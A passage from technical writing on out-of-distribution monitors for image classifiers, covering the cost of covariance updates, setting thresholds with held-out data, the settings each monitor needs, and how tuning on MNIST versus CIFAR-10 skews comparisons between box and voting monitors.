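The monitor must then recompute the inverse, which takes about 9 billion multiply-adds for 2,048 neurons, roughly as many as classifying two images with a ResNet-50. This is little computation, but one new batch can change the score of every input. Ferrari and colleagues apply the updates only while building the detector and freeze it before use.

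Both kinds of monitor need held-out data to set their thresholds. Maciejewski and colleagues compared distances for training and test images on CIFAR-10, using a test statistic that averaged 8.7 with variances only, 8.8 with a shared covariance matrix and 40 with per-class matrices. Even the per-neuron score, which uses only variances, was noticeably higher on new images. A developer aiming for a 5% false alarm rate can expect to come within about 1.4 percentage points of it with 1,000 held-out inputs, and within about 4 points with 100, as might be available when each class has its own threshold.

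The number of other settings depends more on the monitor's design than on whether it models correlation. *Implemented Monitors*, the documentation for Azeem and colleagues' toolkit Monitizer, lists the layers and a clustering threshold as settings for the box monitor, and the layers and their thresholds for the voting monitor. Lee and colleagues' detector needs a threshold, the layers, their weights and the pre-processing strength, while ViM needs only a threshold and a number of dimensions.

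Tuning can easily distort a comparison between monitors. Azeem and colleagues tuned several monitors on MNIST to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of digits. With the settings their random search chose, the voting monitor accepted 71% of digits and the box monitor 91%. The voting monitor caught 99% of the photographs and the box monitor none, but the voting monitor also raised about three times as many false alarms.
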